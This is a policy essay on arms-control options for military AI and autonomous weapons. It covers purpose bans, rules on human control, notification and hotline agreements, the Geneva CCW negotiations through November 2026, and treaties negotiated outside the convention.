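Daley supports such work and calls the goal "filterability". The equipment should keep other secrets out of the data, and the inspected state should be able to confirm that it does, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore those secrets. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. These safeguards also don't limit what intelligence services learn by other means.

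Another reply is to test verification methods jointly before anyone negotiates. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley would like American and Chinese specialists to do the same for AI, at first perhaps through unofficial or parallel exercises. They would agree in advance on what kinds of cheating to test for, and publish how well each method worked without explaining how to defeat it. Politicians would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal was close.

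Specialists could start without exposing many secrets. The H200 measurements used a commercial chip on a private company's equipment, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data. Chinese and American teams could repeat both tests in their own countries and compare results. They would have to work much faster than the nuclear experts did and keep measuring how quickly developers reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

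## Agreements built for changing weapons

Some restraints need less updating than a limit on computing power because they are not based on what a machine can do. A ban can cover a purpose, whatever technology serves it, and a rule on use can apply to any version of a weapon. Two states can also promise to warn each other before a test while they continue to improve their weapons. None of these restraints requires the arms race to have an endpoint, but most restrict states less than a cap would.

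### Banning a purpose

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also take place. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that each of the convention's five protocols sets rules for one category of weapon.

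The laser protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The Hague declaration on gas, by contrast, covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. The protocol sets no limit on power, wavelength or range, so a laser for measuring distance is legal however strong it becomes. Accidental blinding by such a laser does not break the rule, though armies must take precautions against it.

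Both China and the United States had something to give up under the ban on blinding lasers. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes a couple of kilometres away, and the US Army cancelled a similar weapon in the month of the ban. Both countries later joined the protocol, though the United States did so only in 2009. The ban has probably held, despite the lack of inspections, because the weapon was of modest use. Soldiers can already shoot an enemy they can see, and lasers that dazzle people temporarily remained legal.

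The closest equivalent for military AI would be a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which the Red Cross has recommended since 2021. Armies could still let machines shoot down missiles or drones. New software would not make the rule obsolete, because it depends on what a weapon is designed to attack. Inspectors or journalists could look for evidence of a weapon's purpose in training images, manuals, test reports and sales brochures.

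Such a ban would be harder to keep than the one on lasers. A drone that targets trucks also kills their drivers, and an army could add soldiers to a drone's list of targets with a software update. Armies would also have more reason to break this ban than the laser ban, since drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

### Rules on human control

States could instead regulate how commanders use autonomous weapons. The Red Cross proposes limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks. These limits apply to a commander's orders, so they do not depend on how the weapon works.

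A hypothetical example shows what a limit on search area could achieve. Suppose every square kilometre contains five civilian vehicles, and a drone's software mistakes one in 500 of them for a military vehicle. A group of drones that searches two square kilometres will encounter ten civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 percent. If the group searches 200 square kilometres, it will encounter 1,000, and the chance rises to 86 percent. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut this to 18 percent, still nine times the risk of the small search with the worse software.

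Drones could also follow a rule of this kind when their communications are jammed. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot call off its attack, but the drone can store its boundaries and time limit onboard. Checking compliance would be difficult, because outsiders would need the army's records of its orders and attacks. Wreckage found far outside a declared area might expose some violations.

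A requirement for human judgement can fail even when a person approves every attack. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by two outside scholars published at West Point, describes Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that suggested tens of thousands of people as targets. Officers often spent only twenty seconds on each. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts. At twenty seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 an hour, and at the reported error rate of 10 percent, about 18 would be the wrong people. A useful rule would therefore have to specify how much time and information the person must have, and armies in a hurry will resist such requirements.

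### Limits with a revision date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. Eight years was a sensible interval for battleships, but drones that change every six months would go through 16 versions in that time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles change better because it combines a ban defined by purpose with a list that members can revise. It forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet. The list determines which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the list but was already illegal under the general ban. Members voted to add such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack,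 without a new round of ratification.

An agreement on autonomous weapons could combine a lasting rule about human control with a technical annex on what counts as evidence of that control. New START had a weaker provision for new weapons. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) states that Article V let either side raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. The parties then had to discuss the weapon but did not have to limit it.

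A numerical limit is hard to revise if one side gains from the old number. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit on computing power that the parties revise every six months will still let capability grow about 1.7-fold between revisions. A state that gains from this growth can refuse to agree on a new figure. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a formula that lowers the limit automatically unless they all vote to stop it. They would still have to agree on who measures the fall in computing needs, and a state that disliked the result could leave the agreement.

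### Warnings and hotlines

Agreements to give advance notice of missile launches have lasted partly because they restrain very little. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

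For military AI, states could give 24 hours' notice before testing a large swarm near a border or sending a new class of autonomous ship into a disputed sea. Neighbours would then be less likely to mistake either for an attack. States would not need to reveal how the software works, and 24 hours is short enough to be practical however fast the technology changes.

Long notice periods suit weapons that take a long time to build. Péczeli describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the American nuclear weapons agency, for the United States and Russia to exchange plans for missile defence interceptors covering perhaps ten years. They would update the plans annually and promise ample warning, such as three years, before changing them. An interceptor site takes years to build, so neither side would lose much by giving that warning. Ukrainian drone makers, by contrast, could not say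 what they will be producing in three years.

An agreement to give advance notice is easy to check when the event is visible. Satellites and radar detect missile launches, so each side can tell if the other failed to announce one. A swarm test over the sea might also be visible, but a software update that gives ships already in the area more autonomy would not be. Notification is therefore likely to work for the arrival of hardware but miss many changes in what the hardware can do.

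Hotlines let governments communicate quickly after something has gone wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link the next year. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could serve the same purpose if a drone attacked by mistake.

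A call to explain a malfunction helps only if the other government answers and believes the explanation. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A state that had attacked deliberately would also claim a malfunction, so the explanation is more convincing if the caller immediately gives up some military capability, for example by grounding every drone of the same type.

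### The nuclear statement of 2024

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi promised to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each government included the promise in its account of the meeting, but they signed no treaty. The promise is a good test of what a simple rule on use can do, and its terms don't depend on how good anyone's AI is.

The promise covers very little. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept it. A 2023 American declaration, which Péczeli quotes, was broader. It called for human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" would have covered the false warning.

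Nobody can check the promise either, because neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command system. Péczeli suggests that states could deter violations of a related pledge, not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, by threatening to respond in kind. That threat would not work here, because if China handed its launch decision to a machine, the United States would only make itself less safe by doing the same.

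Two years later, the two governments have published no definition of control or method of verification. But the idea has outlasted a change of American president, and the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 extends it to military decisions in general. This version is vaguer because "military decisions" could include anything from launching an invasion to ordering spare parts.

The promise has some value because it sets a public standard that a later official would have to argue against. But neither leader gave up much by making it, so it is poor evidence that the two countries would accept a similar rule for drones, where removing the human can win battles.

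### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, but the principles created no new legal obligations.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft possible rules but not say whether they would be binding. It would meet for ten days a year and report in 2026. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had just asked for a finished treaty by that year. Stop Killer Robots'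 *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) objected that the parties had committed to a low level of ambition for three years.

The group finished on 4 September 2026. The following week, its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that after 30 days of formal meetings the members had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. He called this "a monumental result", according to a machine transcript of his remarks (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

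Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was well below expectations because a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Løvold says the United States and Russia pushed to weaken the text. At talks earlier in the year, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

Support for going further depends on what one counts:

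| Count | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating from the draft text |
| Same position, September 2026 | More than 70 | Negotiating from the draft text |
| Campaigners' count during the November 2026 conference | 98 | Binding rules, or openness to negotiating them |
| Campaigners' worldwide list | 130 | A new treaty |
| UN committee vote, October 2026 | 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument" |

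The figure of 98 states comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its membership. In the UN vote, only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, while nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote is a weaker sign of support for a treaty than the margin suggests, because an instrument need not be binding.

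### Why the governments disagree

The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgement in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing harm to civilians and taking precautions. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, it also argues that a fixed standard of control could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That standard would be very hard to enforce, because outsiders can observe what an operator did but not whether he did it in good faith.

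American officials also think the technology could save lives. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, treats pursuing humanitarian benefits as one of the main challenges for the talks. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a treaty. Mahan objected similarly to banning gas shells in 1899, on the grounds that nobody yet knew what the weapon could do. If the technology keeps changing, opponents of a treaty could make the same objection every year.

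Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or preventive bans. It accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

China's delegate made a much shorter statement, welcoming the experts' report, supporting the development of rules for new technology within the convention, and hoping for a mandate that everyone could accept. China did not vote against the UN resolution. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described with five characteristics. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a drone with an off switch might well be acceptable. China can therefore sound more favourable to a ban than the United States without giving up any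 weapon it is likely to want.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. Austria, speaking for itself in September, argued that technology was moving too fast for more talk and that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining disputes. It also feared that countries would otherwise interpret the law differently.

The Red Cross paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know where or when an attack will happen can hardly judge the harm to civilians. The argument directly answers the American and Russian position, because it means that existing law requires a judgement that the weapon may make impossible. It is strongest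 for weapons that roam widely and much weaker for a drone that searches one field for ten minutes.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a one-year deadline. Løvold quotes the coalition as saying that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. They had two main treaty proposals, one from the group of seven and one from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons.

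| | Days of talks | Result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | 25 | Draft protocol | 2027 |
| Schialer | 30 | Draft protocol | 2028 |
| Adopted | Set over two years | An instrument, legal force undecided | 2028 |

The talks ended early on 21 November. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Jurist reports that the experts must draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

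The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, saw this as proof that diplomacy could still deliver results. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, went to the UN Security Council three days later. In *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), she opposed any weapon that would put the fighting beyond human control.

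The new mandate is a small advance on the old one because the experts will draft an instrument instead of elements for one, and they have a deadline. But the disagreement about legal force, which prevented a treaty mandate in 2026, will remain in 2028, when any party can again block a decision. If drones keep changing every six months, armies will have four more versions by then and will probably depend on them more.

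### A treaty without the major powers

The countries that want binding rules could keep working by consensus and probably get something weaker, or they could write their own treaty elsewhere. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a process outside the convention.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States could let others adopt one and never join. It may still want to stop them, because even a treaty that doesn't bind it would put pressure on its allies and suppliers. The consensus rule lets a state block a protocol that other states want to adopt among themselves, which it could not do if they negotiated outside the convention.

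States have negotiated weapons bans outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) when talks there fell short. In 1996 the CCW produced a weak protocol that restricted anti-personnel landmines without banning them. Canada then invited governments to finish a complete ban within 14 months, and 122 signed it in December 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW talks on them stalled in 2006. Negotiators adopted a treaty banning them 15 months after the first meeting. Russia, China and the United States have not joined either treaty.

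Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, helped by clearance work and the end of older conflicts, but rose again with new wars. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States has laid almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

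The ban on cluster munitions is a less encouraging example. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, after orders dwindled and investors came under pressure. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the present war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and soon afterwards it and four other countries left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A ban without the major powers can last for decades among states that feel safe, but its members may leave when a neighbour outside it becomes dangerous.

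Such a treaty would be harder to make work for autonomous weapons. A government can count its mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, but it can't show that it has permanently removed a capability that a software update can restore. Mines were also old weapons of limited value to most armies in 1997, while drones are becoming central to how armies fight. A Polish government that has given up its promise on mines is unlikely to make a similar one about autonomous drones unless Russia does too.

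Public disapproval might have more effect on suppliers, since many AI companies have civilian customers and employees who care about the company's reputation. The United States has already resisted such pressure. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, the Pentagon rejected contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic and insisted on access for "any lawful use". A treaty that the United States had not joined would leave those weapons lawful for American forces, so the phrase would still cover them.

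Weaker rules that include the major powers would be better if they changed what those powers do. The text agreed in September gives little reason to expect this, because Russia accepts human control only if each state defines it, and the United States rejects the term. Voluntary guidelines along those lines would permit almost everything their armies now plan. The stronger argument for staying in the talks is that the militaries keep explaining their systems and legal views to one another, which In den Bosch considered as valuable as the report itself.

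States could use the two years in Geneva to draft detailed rules, then take the text elsewhere if a few governments block it. States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote within a week. China joined it in 2020. The threat to leave might also make the Geneva talks more productive, if the 98 states are willing to carry it out. Some of them are only open to negotiating and may not want a treaty that their allies oppose.

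### Managing the competition

Péczeli, who works at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks arms control should restrict the most destabilising uses of new technology but not try to limit its development, and should let the competition continue. She points out that great powers have often used arms control to preserve their advantages, and that in 1961 the founders of the field, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, saw arms control as compatible with deterrence.

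She prefers binding treaties for weapons that inspectors can count, such as some hypersonic missiles. For AI she mostly recommends informal commitments, because governments can agree on them faster, change them more easily and skip ratification. Her examples include promises not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and to keep satellites out of zones of perhaps 700 kilometres around other countries' early-warning satellites. She accepts that informal commitments usually lack verification and that governments can easily drop them.

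This approach fits what the major powers have been willing to sign, and it doesn't depend on any of them having enough weapons. But it lets the arms race continue. None of these measures would reduce the Pentagon's drone budget or Chinese drone production, or give an army a reason to test its software for longer. They would also cover only the dangers that officials had already recognised, while engineers went on creating others.

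The objection is weaker when the main danger is an accident or a misunderstanding, because a warning before a swarm test reduces that danger however many swarms each side owns. It is stronger when the race itself undermines the safeguard. A hotline, for example, is useful only while leaders have a few minutes to talk. If both sides allowed their software to return fire within seconds, the fighting would start before leaders could talk. To keep the hotline useful, they would have to agree that some systems must wait for a human order, which would limit the speed they are competing for.
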